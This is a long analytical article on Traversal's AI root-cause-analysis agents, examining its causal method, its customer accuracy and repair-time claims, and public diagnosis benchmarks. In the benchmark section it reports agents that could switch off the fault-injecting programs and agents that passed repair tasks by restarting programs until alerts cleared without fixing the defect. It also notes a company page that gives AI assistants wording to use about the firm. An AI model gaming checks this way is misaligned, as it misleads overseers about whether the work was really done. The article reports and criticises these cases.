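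That would be a good way to test a possible cause, but someone must first suspect the settings change, and finding what to suspect is usually the hard part of RCA. The paper estimates the effects of known treatments, while an on-call engineer has to find the unknown cause of a failure. The paper also doesn't test Traversal's product, which didn't exist in 2020. Columbia Engineering reports that Agarwal saw a chance to apply his causal research to software failures, but that doesn't show which of his methods ended up in the product.

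Agrawal has called tracing failures through services "almost the identical problem" to his gene research with the biomedical Broad Institute. That research dealt with experiments in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene and see how the others responded. The mathematics may be nearly the same, but the data are quite different, because disabling a gene is a real intervention, the do(X) of the formula, and no bank would let Traversal disable its services one by one to observe the effects.

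New releases and configuration changes are the closest substitute for a biologist's experiments, but several often happen at once, and engineers choose when to make them. Traversal also uses natural variation. For example, random bursts of traffic slow the database a little every day, and the software can detect which services slow down afterward. This evidence is useful but weaker, because many measurements rise every morning and fall every night whether or not they affect each other.

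### Missing data, wrong clocks and feedback loops

The agents' most important limit is that they depend on what the data contain. Agarwal said that they do best when every step from the symptom to the cause is somewhere in the data, and worse when it isn't. His co-founder Agrawal used the scale for self-driving cars, where level 5 is full autonomy, to put Traversal at level 4 when the data contain the root cause and at level 2 when they don't. At level 2, the agents find useful symptoms and a person has to work out the rest. Traversal sometimes then advises the customer to record more data.

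If nobody had logged the settings change at 14:00, for example, the search would end at the slow database. The engine might report the database as the root cause, and nothing in the data would contradict it. The same problem arises when a failure starts with an outside supplier, because customers can rarely see a supplier's telemetry. Agarwal expects more failures to start with suppliers that don't deliver the service they promised.

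The timing test depends on accurate clocks. Suppose the report job did use the orders database, but the clock on its machine ran two minutes fast. A spike at 14:01 would be recorded as 14:03, and the engine would reject the job for coming too late, even if it had caused the slowdown. Clocks can fail, as PagerDuty's time servers did when they drifted. Coarse measurements cause a similar problem. If the shop's tools save one figure every five minutes, the engine can't tell the order of events between 14:00 and 14:04.

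Feedback loops make the position test harder to apply. Many services send a query again when the reply is late. In the online shop, these repeated queries would slow the database further and cause more repeats, so checkout would be both downstream and upstream of the database. Software can handle this by treating each service at each moment as a separate item, so that checkout at 14:03 affects the database at 14:04. This again requires precise times. A loop can also prolong an outage after its original cause has been fixed. An engineer who restored the old settings at 14:10 might find the database just as slow until someone limited the repeated queries.

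### Does a failure have one root cause?

Traversal's *Why Root Cause Analysis Breaks at Enterprise Scale* defines the root cause of a failure as "the single change or condition that produced" its symptoms. The company says fixing that cause prevents the same kind of failure from recurring.

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other risky fields, rejected the idea of a single root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems always contain many small faults and have many defenses against them. A serious failure happens only when several faults combine, none of which would be enough alone. He thought people name a single root cause because they want something specific to blame.

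The online shop fits his description. The settings change was harmful because the database was already busy. Perhaps a reviewer approved the change without testing it under realistic traffic, and both services depended on one database with no spare. If any one of these conditions had been absent, customers might not have noticed a problem. Restoring the old settings would end the outage, but the next untested change could cause another one.

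Agarwal partly agrees with Cook. Stack Overflow's *Code isn’t the only thing causing your production failures* (2026) introduces an interview with him about how failures come from interactions between systems as well as from code. If so, attributing a failure to "the single change" often simplifies its cause.

Naming a single cause is still useful during an outage. The on-call engineer needs to know what to undo, and "restore the settings from before 14:00" is a better answer than a complete account of how the company reviews its changes. Cook's objection matters more afterward, when a team decides how to prevent the next failure. A postmortem that stopped at the settings change would leave the missing test and spare database unaddressed.

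### What engineers receive

Traversal's descriptions also differ on whether the engine finds one cause or several. In the post that introduced the engine, Traversal promises "a single, causally consistent diagnosis" and says the result isn't a ranked list of anomalies. In a shorter description, the company says the engine converges on "the few that hold up". The post about Traversal MCP mentions "ranked hypotheses", and in the 2025 talk Traversal showed engineers several candidates with a confidence level for each. When two or three explanations remain plausible, showing engineers a short list with the evidence attached is more honest than giving them a single diagnosis, and it gives them a reason to check the first explanation before acting on it.

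Most engineers see the results in Slack or Microsoft Teams, through Traversal's Workers. A Worker follows the whole incident channel and transcripts of the live call, and decides when to investigate and when to post. Traversal says it designed Workers to post only when they have something useful to add, because a badly timed message can mislead engineers during an outage.

ZenML reports that Traversal aims to give a first finding in under two minutes, while the full investigation may continue for over an hour. The first finding is less certain because it comes from a small part of the search, so engineers who act on it take a bigger risk than those who wait.

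According to Traversal, Alert Workers run on the same engine but save computation by reusing earlier investigations of similar alerts. Reuse makes sense when the same harmless alert fires every night, but it could repeat a mistake if an earlier investigation identified the wrong service as the cause and nobody corrected it.

With Traversal MCP, a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask what is wrong in production without opening another tool. Claude Code can also check the Production World Model while it writes new code. If the shop's developers asked for a new page that reads from the orders database, Claude Code could see that the database is already near its limit and store a copy of the data elsewhere. The benefit depends on the model being accurate, because a missing dependency would mislead both Claude Code and the agents that investigate failures.

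When an incident ends, the Worker drafts the postmortem. It also sends the team an assessment of its own performance, including whether it found the root cause, what data it lacked and where it could have been faster. Traversal uses a more detailed version of this assessment to improve the product. Having the Worker draft the postmortem could make the agents harder to evaluate. In 2025, Agrawal said the best way to measure their accuracy was to compare their answers with the postmortem after a real incident. At that time, engineers had to work out the cause themselves. If they now approve a draft the Worker wrote, a wrong diagnosis could end up in the postmortem and be counted as correct.

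## What do Traversal's own figures and customer accounts show?

Traversal's main claims are that its agents find the right root cause 82% of the time and take less than five minutes on average. It also claims that monthly investigations grew from 513 to nearly 73,000 during 2026. All three figures come from the company, and TrustList took the growth in investigations from Traversal's funding announcement.

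### What counts as an accurate diagnosis

The 82% figure comes from a single customer. In a case study of 4 March 2026, Traversal (2026) describes a pilot at a financial services company in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. The figure covers only the applications in the pilot, and only where Traversal could connect to the monitoring tools it needed. Traversal doesn't say how many incidents it counted, who judged the answers or how exact an answer had to be. The figure could reflect 820 correct answers out of 1,000 or nine out of eleven, and with only eleven incidents the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

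By May, Traversal was listing "over 82%" among its general results in *AI Info*, with no pilot attached to it.

A cryptocurrency exchange ran a test with a much clearer method. Over four days, two of its senior engineers replayed 25 past incidents and scored the agents' answers. Traversal reports 75% accuracy, but it counts answers as accurate if they named the exact cause or substantially narrowed the search. The agents named the exact cause in roughly a third of cases, or about eight incidents. Traversal doesn't say who picked the 25 from the more than 1,800 incidents the exchange has each year.

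Figures from other customers rest on still other definitions:

| Customer | Accuracy | What counted as a success | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100 financial company | 82% | An accurate root cause, not defined further | Not stated |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | 75% | The exact cause or a much narrower search | Two of the exchange's engineers |
| DigitalOcean (cloud computing) | 73% | Finding the relevant logs, metrics or code changes | Not stated |
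| PepsiCo | Over 80% | Not defined | Not stated |
| Harvey (legal AI) | 92% | A "helpful" root cause | Not stated |
| Cloudways (web hosting) | Over 90% or over 95% | An accurate diagnosis of a hosting problem | Not stated |

The financial company's score would be close to 100% by the exchange's definition, because Traversal says its agents helped narrow the search in the remaining cases there. If the 82% refers to exact answers, the comparable figure at the exchange is about 33%. Time with the product may explain part of the gap, since the exchange got its results within seven days of installing it, while the financial company took up to six months to bring it into everyday use. The choice of applications for the pilot could explain more. A company trying Traversal should probably expect a result closer to the exchange's at first, since the exchange's own engineers did the scoring.

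DigitalOcean's 73% is a looser measure of success than it seems, because an agent could apparently count as successful if it showed an engineer the right log line but then blamed something else.

The highest accuracy figures come from Cloudways, which probably also has the easiest problems. Full disks and floods of unwanted traffic are very common and usually leave clear signs on one machine. Cloudways reports accuracy above 90% during a public trial, while its head of managed hosting says "95%+" in a quotation on Traversal's website.

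On its *Why Traversal* page, Traversal also claims a false positive rate below 1%. This may mean that the engine wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of the explanations it tests. With a thousand explanations per search, that could still leave several false ones. The figure could mean that fewer than 1% of diagnoses are wrong only if the agents give no diagnosis in nearly all the cases they fail to solve.

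### The five-minute average

In *AI Info*, Traversal says the average time to root cause across its customers is "under 5 minutes". It doesn't say whether it measures that time from the fault, the alert or the start of the investigation, or whether the average includes investigations that never found a cause. Excluding those investigations would make the agents look faster by removing the hardest cases.

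Traversal's figures for individual customers are often slower. Harvey's median time to a final answer is 10 minutes, and the one incident that Traversal describes in detail at DigitalOcean took 11. Both are compatible with a five-minute average if customers also have many easy problems. Suppose that three-quarters of investigations take 2 minutes, as in a Cloudways example, and the rest take 10:

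(0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 4 minutes

The average would be under five minutes even though none of the harder investigations was.

### How 82% accuracy can go with a 32% cut in repair time

At the financial company, Traversal reports a 32% reduction in MTTR alongside the 82% accuracy. The two figures are compatible because diagnosis is only part of MTTR. If the agents speed up nothing else, then:

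cut in MTTR = share of repair time spent on diagnosis × cut in diagnosis time

If diagnosis takes 40% of the time and the agents cut it by 80%, MTTR falls by 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. A 100-minute incident would last 68 minutes, because diagnosis would take 8 minutes instead of 40 and everything else would still take 60.

The agents' wrong answers reduce the time saved. If a correct answer cuts diagnosis time by 90% and a wrong one saves nothing, 82% accuracy cuts diagnosis time by about 74% overall. Diagnosis would then have to make up 43% of MTTR for MTTR to fall by 32%, and more if engineers wasted time on the wrong answers.

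The cryptocurrency exchange is a very different case. Its engineers spent 95% of repair time looking for the relevant signals and only 5% deploying a fix, so it had much more to gain from faster diagnosis. Yet Traversal projects an MTTR cut of just over 40% there, which implies that the agents would cut diagnosis time by only about 42%. That fits their weaker results. If exact answers (33% of cases) saved 90% of diagnosis time, partial answers (42%) saved 30% and the rest saved nothing, the overall saving would be:

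(0.33 × 0.90) + (0.42 × 0.30) = 0.42

Traversal has also claimed an 85% cut in MTTR, which would be much harder to achieve. Diagnosis would have to account for at least 85% of MTTR, or the agents would have to speed up the repairs too.

### Was the 32% measured?

The 32% was probably an estimate of how much sooner incidents could have ended. Traversal's case study states the figure without qualification, but a week later, in an announcement about new managers, Traversal called it a "32 percent reduction in potential mean time to resolution". The case study also refers to a "potential investigation time reduction" during the pilot, and says that Traversal "will complete" root cause analysis in minutes. An estimate of time that could have been saved usually assumes that engineers would notice the agents' answer, believe it and act on it without delay.

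Measuring a reduction would require comparing incidents handled with the agents to similar incidents that engineers handled without them. Google made such a comparison for its own diagnostic system and found a 10% reduction in the time to mitigate.

Traversal has since dropped the qualifications. In its post about the Causal Search Engine, it says the financial company "achieved" the reduction and doesn't mention a pilot. Its home page credits the 32% to Amex by name, so the anonymous customer behind Traversal's most quoted results is almost certainly American Express, which is also one of its investors.

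Traversal's *AI site reliability trusted by Fortune 100 enterprises* includes a sentence from the case study among its customer quotations. The sentence, about completing root cause analysis in minutes, was Traversal's own forecast in the case study, but the quotation changes "will complete" to "completes".

### Two averages for the same announcement

Two versions of the March 2026 announcement about Amex Ventures are online, with different figures. In the press version, Traversal says it has reduced MTTR by an average of 40% across its enterprise clients. In the version on its own website, the figure is 85%, and the wording around it is the same. Both versions omit the number of clients and whether the average includes projections.

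The 40% figure is far more believable than the 85% average. Traversal has published MTTR cuts of 32% for American Express, 38% for DigitalOcean, 70% for Cloudways and a projected 40% or more for the cryptocurrency exchange. These average about 45%. For the overall average to be 85%, other customers would need to have done much better than the ones Traversal advertises.

The 85% might really be a cut in diagnosis time. Cloudways' diagnostic tool, built with Traversal, reduced average troubleshooting time from 30–40 minutes to 5 or 6, a cut of about 84%, according to webhosting.today (2026). That cut would also fit the 70% cut in MTTR if troubleshooting had taken up about five-sixths of Cloudways' repair time.

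*AI Info* also gives the higher number, as an improvement of "over 85%" in "MTTR/MTTD". MTTD usually means the mean time to detect a problem, which is a different measure from MTTR. The page also includes guidelines for how AI assistants should describe the company, such as calling Traversal the "creator and leader of AI SRE" and not describing it as an observability product. Someone who asks a chatbot about Traversal may therefore get the 85% figure without learning that it came from Traversal's marketing.

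### What counts as an investigation

Traversal's customers ran more than 150,000 investigations in the quarter before the funding round, and over 4,000 engineers used the results, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. That is about 37 investigations per engineer, or nearly three a week, so most of them can't have been about serious failures. The count includes general questions about how systems are running, and Traversal says about two-thirds of the product's use now goes beyond root cause analysis.

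In a more detailed breakdown released in the summer of 2026, Traversal reported 71,400 investigations in the previous quarter, covering 1,000 major incidents, 15,000 minor ones and 5,000 changes to production. If each of these 21,000 events had one investigation, 71% of the investigations concerned something else. The share would be smaller if engineers investigated some incidents several times. Customers had also started using the agents to check equipment records and find savings, and one engineer identified redundant logging that cost more than $1 million a year. This work is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the agents can find the cause of an outage.

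The agents can also start investigations on their own. At DigitalOcean, they begin work within seconds of engineers opening a new incident channel, and they watch the main alert channels continuously. The number of investigations can therefore grow quickly without more engineers using the product. PepsiCo has about 500,000 alerts a month. If the agents investigated one in seven, they would run about 71,000 investigations, nearly as many as Traversal reports for all its customers.

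Something like this seems to have happened on a smaller scale. Between January and the summer, monthly users grew about 14-fold. Investigations grew 46-fold, from 513 at the start of the year to a monthly average of 23,800 in the quarter that Traversal reported that summer, so investigations per user roughly tripled. Automatic investigations would have this effect, although existing users may also have found more to ask about.

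The starting figure of 513 is puzzling because it is far lower than the figures Traversal has given for Cloudways alone. In October 2025, a few months before the company-wide figure of 513, Traversal said its system was performing over 1,000 investigations a day at Cloudways, or about 30,000 a month. A later version of the same case study gives more than 125,000 a year, or over 10,000 a month. Traversal presumably left Cloudways out of the 513. If the 73,000 includes Cloudways, part of the growth comes from a change in what Traversal counts.

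### Stories from the bank, Cloudways, DigitalOcean and PepsiCo

Traversal chooses which successes to publicize, so a single story can be evidence that its agents have solved a real problem, but not of how often they do. Its summer figures included 16,000 incidents in one quarter. If the agents had solved only 1% of them, Traversal would still have had 160 successes to choose from.

Agarwal's story about the bank is the least informative. The agents traced the second login failure in five minutes, but the bank already knew by then that a slow database had caused the first. Traversal's agents can learn from records of past incidents, and an engineer who remembered the first failure would also have checked the database early. In Dina and Mullick's retelling, Agarwal doesn't name the bank or say how long the second repair took.

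The Cloudways account is more precise. A customer's WordPress site slowed down at 2:07 p.m., and Traversal began investigating a minute later. By 2:10 it had found a group of internet addresses that were flooding the site with traffic. At 2:12 it proposed blocking them, and at 2:13 the customer fixed the problem with one click. In its October 2025 case study, Traversal says support staff would normally have spent 60 to 90 minutes on this kind of problem. Webhosting.today puts the earlier average at 30 to 40 minutes, about half that, so Traversal may have picked a case that would have taken unusually long by hand. MTTR can also fall further at Cloudways than elsewhere because the customer's one click replaced much of the repair work as well as the diagnosis.

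In DigitalOcean's example, 58 minutes passed between customers noticing a problem and the agents starting to diagnose it. At 4:54 p.m., customers noticed that they couldn't choose a region when creating a virtual machine. The problem reached the operations team at 5:45, and engineers opened an incident channel at 5:52. The agents identified a recent code change as the cause at 6:03, and the engineers undid it and restored service by 6:20. Traversal (2025) describes this as a fix in 28 minutes, counting from when the channel opened, but customers waited 86 minutes.

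Even so, the agents probably saved a lot of time. If engineers had needed an hour to find the cause instead of 11 minutes, the incident would have lasted 135 minutes. The agents would have shortened it by 36%, close to the 38% average Traversal reports for DigitalOcean.

Other parts of the DigitalOcean account are less consistent. The company's technology chief at the time said that Traversal's agents had "knocked it out of the park" every time in testing, but on the same page Traversal reports success in 73% of incidents. The page also gives the time saved as both 3,600 and 36,000 engineering hours a year. About 50 engineers use the product each month, so the lower figure would be 72 hours a year each and the higher one 720, more than a third of a working year. The lower figure, which Traversal now uses on its home page, is surely the right one. DigitalOcean owns Cloudways, as webhosting.today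 notes, so two of Traversal's best-documented customers belong to the same group.

Traversal's estimate of the time saved at PepsiCo assumes that its agents save engineers about 10 minutes on every high-priority alert. At more than 100 such alerts a day, that comes to about 500 hours a month. If engineers spent half of that time checking the agents' work, the saving would be about 250 hours. Traversal's estimate for the cryptocurrency exchange is even more optimistic. Its headline figure is 2,000 senior engineering hours "reclaimed" each month, which is all the time that senior staff spend answering colleagues' questions in about a dozen support channels. To save that much, the agents would have to answer every question without help.

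Customers' decisions after a trial are better evidence than these estimates, because expanding the use of a product takes money and effort. The cryptocurrency exchange chose Traversal after comparing it with rival products. Nubank is expanding its use of Traversal in stages, although its chief executive wrote after five weeks that it was still early. PepsiCo tried the agents on four applications and then approved a plan to use them on 66.

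## How do AI agents score on public tests of failure diagnosis?

Traversal's 82% accuracy figure comes from a pilot, and the company hasn't published how many incidents the pilot covered or what counted as a correct answer. Public tests, or benchmarks, set both in advance and use the same failures, telemetry and scoring rule for every agent. Top scores in 2026 range from about 25% on one test to 90% or more on others, partly because the tests differ in what an agent has to identify.

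### Breaking a system on purpose

Test builders need failures with known causes. Datadog collected real ones by working with hundreds of its own teams to label past incidents. Each test case pairs the true cause with a saved copy of the signals available at the time. Few outsiders can get such records, so most public tests rely on fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a running system and recording what happens. The organizers might kill a program, overload a machine or change a setting, usually in a demonstration application such as an online shop with simulated customers.

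Many injected faults are useless as test cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, a 2025 paper on building harder tests, reports that 9,152 injections yielded 1,430 validated cases, or about 16%. Presumably many of the other faults caused no harm that a user would notice.

The kind of fault the organizers introduce also matters. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between injecting a symptom and injecting a defect. If the organizers use a tool to drop network traffic, the application has no defect, and the only repair is to switch off the tool. If they instead give a service the wrong port number, an agent can find and correct the setting, as an engineer would in a real outage.

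The agent then gets the telemetry, either as recorded files or through tools connected to a live system. Recorded files are easy to reuse and give every agent the same data. A live system lets the agent run a command, see what changes and attempt a repair.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (January 2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of recorded telemetry. Each case covers a 30-minute window, and the root cause consists of a component, a reason and a start time, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). For the online shop with the slow database, a full answer might be "orders database, too little memory, 14:00". Scoring is all or nothing, according to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, so an agent that gets the component and reason right but the time wrong scores zero.

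When the test launched, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.9%. *DataTrace* (2026), a paper from November, reports that strong models still score well under 50%.

AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, two other early tests, gave agents live systems, but in both, the programs that injected the faults ran where agents could find them and turn them off. Clark and colleagues also report that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. AIOpsLab scored detection, localization, diagnosis and repair as separate exercises, whereas in a real incident each stage depends on what the engineer learned in the one before. The early scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

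### Stricter scoring and vaguer reports

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a newer version of ITBench with 59 tasks. The organizers keep 19 private, so models can't have learned those answers in training. An agent reads a recorded snapshot of a failure in a Kubernetes cluster and lists every component responsible. It scores zero if it misses any of them, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, if two components caused the failure and the agent lists both plus two others, it gets 50%.

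Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

Longer investigations didn't produce better answers in May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Agents that kept searching tended to add symptoms, or the tool that had injected the fault, to their lists of suspected causes. Naming the tool is arguably correct because it caused the failure, but engineers at a real company wouldn't need that answer.

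Traversal built its own test with researchers at Columbia and Cornell Tech, and three of Traversal's founders co-wrote the paper. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, describes 1,079 tasks set in an online shop made up of 19 services, which produced more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry over six days. Agents get live telemetry tools and the source code, but the opening report may say only that users are having trouble with the site. Some tasks contain no fault, to test whether an agent invents one.

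The best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty, and in 10% of the hardest tasks, which began with the vaguest reports. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations. Without the source code, each model's score fell by between 9 and 16 percentage points. This suggests that telemetry often shows where a failure is but not why it happened, and it supports Traversal's decision to read customers' code as well.

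### General-purpose agents against specialists and causal methods

A customer choosing an AI SRE product would want to know whether special machinery for diagnosis beats a good general model with access to the data. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested this on RCAtlas, a set of 90 cases from eight public datasets. They gave every method the same telemetry and counted how often its first answer named the faulty component:

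| Method | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | 77.2% |
| A simple agent that writes database queries | 72.8% |
| One question to a model, with prepared evidence | 65.3% |
| Five published agents built for RCA | 15.6% to 53.3% |
| NSigma, which looks for unusually high measurements | 38.9% |
| Three methods that use causal discovery or inference | 5.9% to 18.9% |
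| Random guessing | 5.5% |

The figures for agents are averages over two or three mid-priced models. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex averaged 87.0% over three runs. Its best run, with more reasoning, reached 88.9%, and each case cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes.

One case, in which a fault cut off an online shop's inventory service, shows why the specialists lost. The service produced no errors of its own because requests had stopped arriving. The evidence was in the shopping cart's logs, where "Connection refused" appeared 609 times during the fault and 43 times before it. Codex and the simple query agent both found the message and identified inventory as the source of the fault. One specialist followed a built-in procedure that didn't include checking the logs, and blamed the cart. NSigma gives high scores only to measurements that rise, so it ranked inventory's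 falling request count second to last out of 373.

The causal methods, including CIRCA, can't read log messages like that one. Their low scores don't measure Traversal's product, which combines such methods with language models, but they do weaken the idea that causal statistics alone give a company a large advantage.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 500 of the 1,430 validated cases. With the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, four general-purpose agents named the right service in 65% to 80% of cases, while five agents built for RCA did so in 43% to 53%.

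Cognition's Devin Oncall competes with Traversal. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue from the company's own experience that custom graph designs and classical machine learning made up for the weaknesses of earlier models but become a hindrance as models improve. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues nearly the opposite, that agents working from raw telemetry stop improving as systems get larger and noisier, because they have to work out the system's structure during the investigation.

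Both companies are defending their own designs. The public results favor Cognition, at least on small systems where an agent can search everything, but they don't rule out Traversal's approach on large ones. Bi and colleagues found that imposed procedures did harm when they didn't fit the case. Optional structure, such as a dependency graph that an agent can consult or ignore, could still help.

### The right culprit with the wrong explanation

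An agent can name the right service without understanding how the failure spread. Lu and colleagues checked for this by working out the route each fault took from service to service and comparing it with the agent's account. They scored the links in that account with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct links ÷ (links the agent gave + links in the true route)

The best combination of model and agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai, an open-source research agent. It named the right service in 90.0% of cases, but in those cases its average F1 score for links was 0.67. An agent that gave three links would score 0.67 if the true route also had three and two matched. In OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original test, agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified route 61.5% of the time.

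A wrong link can waste an engineer's time, especially if the engineer checks the explanation before acting on it. Longer routes from the fault to the alarm are also harder to trace. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault was two links from the alarm to 57.1% when it was five links away. With Sonnet, it stayed between 86% and 97%. Five links is far fewer than the 20 steps that Traversal says its engine can follow.

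Lu and colleagues also classified the mistakes behind the wrong answers. The commonest ones by Sonnet, in 50 failed investigations, were:

- **Reversing the direction of a fault (86%).** The agent misread which side of a call had gone wrong, for example by blaming checkout for the database's slowness.
- **Naming a kind of fault outside the permitted list (82%).** This is partly a failure to follow the test's instructions.
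- **Claiming a link without testing it (54%).** The agent said one service had broken another but never looked at the calls between them.
- **Blaming the loudest symptom (42%).** A service with many errors drew attention away from a quieter culprit.

Qwen more often failed to look at the data at all. In 64% of its 104 failures, it never checked the relevant machine's resources, such as memory, and in 52%, it never compared the incident with normal behavior.

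Traversal applies three tests to each possible cause. Its position test should catch a reversed fault, the most common of these errors. Its timing test may add less with a strong model, since only 4% of Sonnet's failures involved not checking whether the cause came first. Lu and colleagues found that adding a self-audit and an overview of the available data to existing agents raised accuracy in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 points.

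In SREGym, agents that misdiagnosed a failure still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some applied a familiar remedy that happened to work, and others kept trying until the symptoms went away. When agents diagnosed the failure correctly, they fixed it in 68% to 89% of cases.

### How much can 60 cases show?

A score is an estimate of how an agent would do on similar failures, and a small test gives a rough one. The usual 95% margin of error is:

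margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of cases. For a score of 50% on 60 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 60), or about 13 points, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take more than 1,000 cases.

| Test | Cases | High score in 2026 | Margin in points | What the agent must name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
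| OpenRCA | 335 | 34.9% | 5 | Component, reason and time |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | 56.2% | 13 | Every responsible component |
| RCAtlas | 90 | 88.9% | 6 | One faulty component |
| Lu and colleagues' sample | 500 | 90.0% | 3 | One faulty service |
| SREGym (diagnosis, May) | 90 | 72.6% | 9 | Component, details and extent of the fault |
| ORCA-Bench (medium difficulty) | Up to 1,079 | 25.3% | At least 3 | Every root cause |

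The margins of error are calculated as if each case were simply right or wrong and independent of the others. ITBench-AA gives partial credit, so its margin is slightly too wide. ORCA-Bench's margin is probably too narrow, because its tasks come from six days of one online shop's operation, and many of them may describe the same fault in different words.

The two scores near 90% come from tests that require the agent to identify only the faulty service or other component. An agent that named the orders database would pass both without finding that someone had changed its settings. On OpenRCA, it would also have to give the reason for the failure and the time it happened.

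Comparing two agents on the same cases is more precise than comparing two margins, because both agents face the same hard cases. Small leads can still be luck. On one model, asking a single question beat the best specialist agents in RCAtlas by 5.9 points, but Bi and colleagues found the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also ran Codex three times on the same 90 cases with a cheap model and got 62%, 69% and 76%. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex's three results were within about a point of each other.

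Some tests are far smaller. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth tested six models on five incidents, and three models fixed all five. A model with a true success rate of only 50% would fix all five about once in every 32 runs of the test.

An overall average can also mislead a buyer. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examine results from 11 systems and warn against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for any one system. A bank, for example, would do better to look at the results for systems that resemble its own.

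### Noise, strange faults and missing knowledge

SREGym is closer to production than most tests because it includes minor, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Every agent's diagnosis got worse with this noise. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

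Unfamiliar kinds of failure caused a bigger drop in scores. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 81.4% of the 43 new problems that resembled those in earlier tests, but only 38.5% of the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. In one of these 13, a machine occasionally failed to read from its disk. Claude Code and Stratus, a specialist SRE agent, each tried to diagnose it three times. Both attributed the failure to the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk.

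Thirteen problems is a small sample, however. Claude Code did better on them with noise (51.3%) than without it, probably by chance. The drop on the new failures is less likely to be chance, because Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 also did much worse on them.

No public test here approaches the scale of a large company's data. Traversal points out that production systems can generate petabytes of telemetry a day. At one petabyte a day, a system would generate OpenRCA's entire 68 gigabytes in about six seconds. An agent can search nearly all the data in a test, but at a bank it has to choose what to query and wait for each reply. OpenRCA also omits software releases and configuration changes, which are often the best clues in a real incident.

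Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In one OpenRCA case, the official cause is high memory use on a database at 14:57, but Traversal found that memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time. An agent could only guess the fault from such a record. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from eight datasets and rejected 194, including 56 in which they found no evidence of the fault.

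Removing cases with missing evidence makes a test fairer but also easier than production, where such incidents still occur. RCAtlas also excludes cases with several simultaneous faults. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a test in which faults overlap in a running system and the agent isn't told when one begins.

The tests also leave out undocumented staff knowledge, which could make the scores too low for some products. A tested agent is new to the system, while Traversal's agents may have spent months reading a customer's past incidents and staff discussions, which should help with familiar problems. Gong and colleagues still expect general models to do worse in real companies than in ORCA-Bench, because the systems are larger and much of what engineers know about them is unwritten.

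Human engineers mostly serve as judges in these tests. In SREGym, an AI model grades each diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. That makes the grading credible, but without knowing how many of the 90 problems an on-call engineer would have solved in the same half hour, we can't tell whether a score of 70% is better or worse than a person's. Google's controlled comparison, in which its system's advice cut mitigation time by 10%, is closer to what a customer wants to know.

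### Scores from Traversal and its competitors

Traversal doesn't appear to have published a score for its own product on any of these tests. In its article on OpenRCA, the company explains why a high score there would prove little, and its summary of ORCA-Bench gives results for only five general models. Comparing the 25.3% on ORCA-Bench with the 82% from the pilot can't show how much Traversal's software adds to a model, because the figures come from different incidents and may use different definitions of success.

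Devin Oncall correctly diagnosed and repaired 100% of the problems in Cognition's evaluation on SREGym in October 2026. The best agent in May had diagnosed and repaired 60.7%. Cognition's chart is labeled "SREGym-Lite", which suggests a smaller selection of problems, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Even so, a perfect score suggests that agents have improved quickly since the spring and that the test may soon be too easy to distinguish the best products.

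Datadog also used SREGym for the release of Scout 1.0, its first model built for SRE investigations, according to Clark and colleagues. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that the company also tested Scout on real production alerts, which are more realistic than a demonstration shop. Outsiders can't rerun that test, however.

Traversal could run its product on ORCA-Bench more easily than anyone else. It says the benchmark lets it measure every change to its system against the same set of incidents, so it may already know its product's score.

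## Does AI-written code make software less reliable?

Traversal argues that AI is writing code faster than people can keep it running. Anish Agarwal told Hall (2026), in *How Traversal Prevents Million-Dollar Outages*, that the amount of code is "blowing up", that "no one has context of the code", and that outages are getting much worse as a result. Dina reports that he also said in November that this software breaks "in fundamentally new ways".

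He also told Hall that the trouble began before generative AI, because software was already producing more data every year while the number of people who could troubleshoot it well stayed flat. If he's right, Traversal would have customers even if AI wrote perfect code.

The parts of the argument need separate evidence, because software can fail more often without getting any worse:

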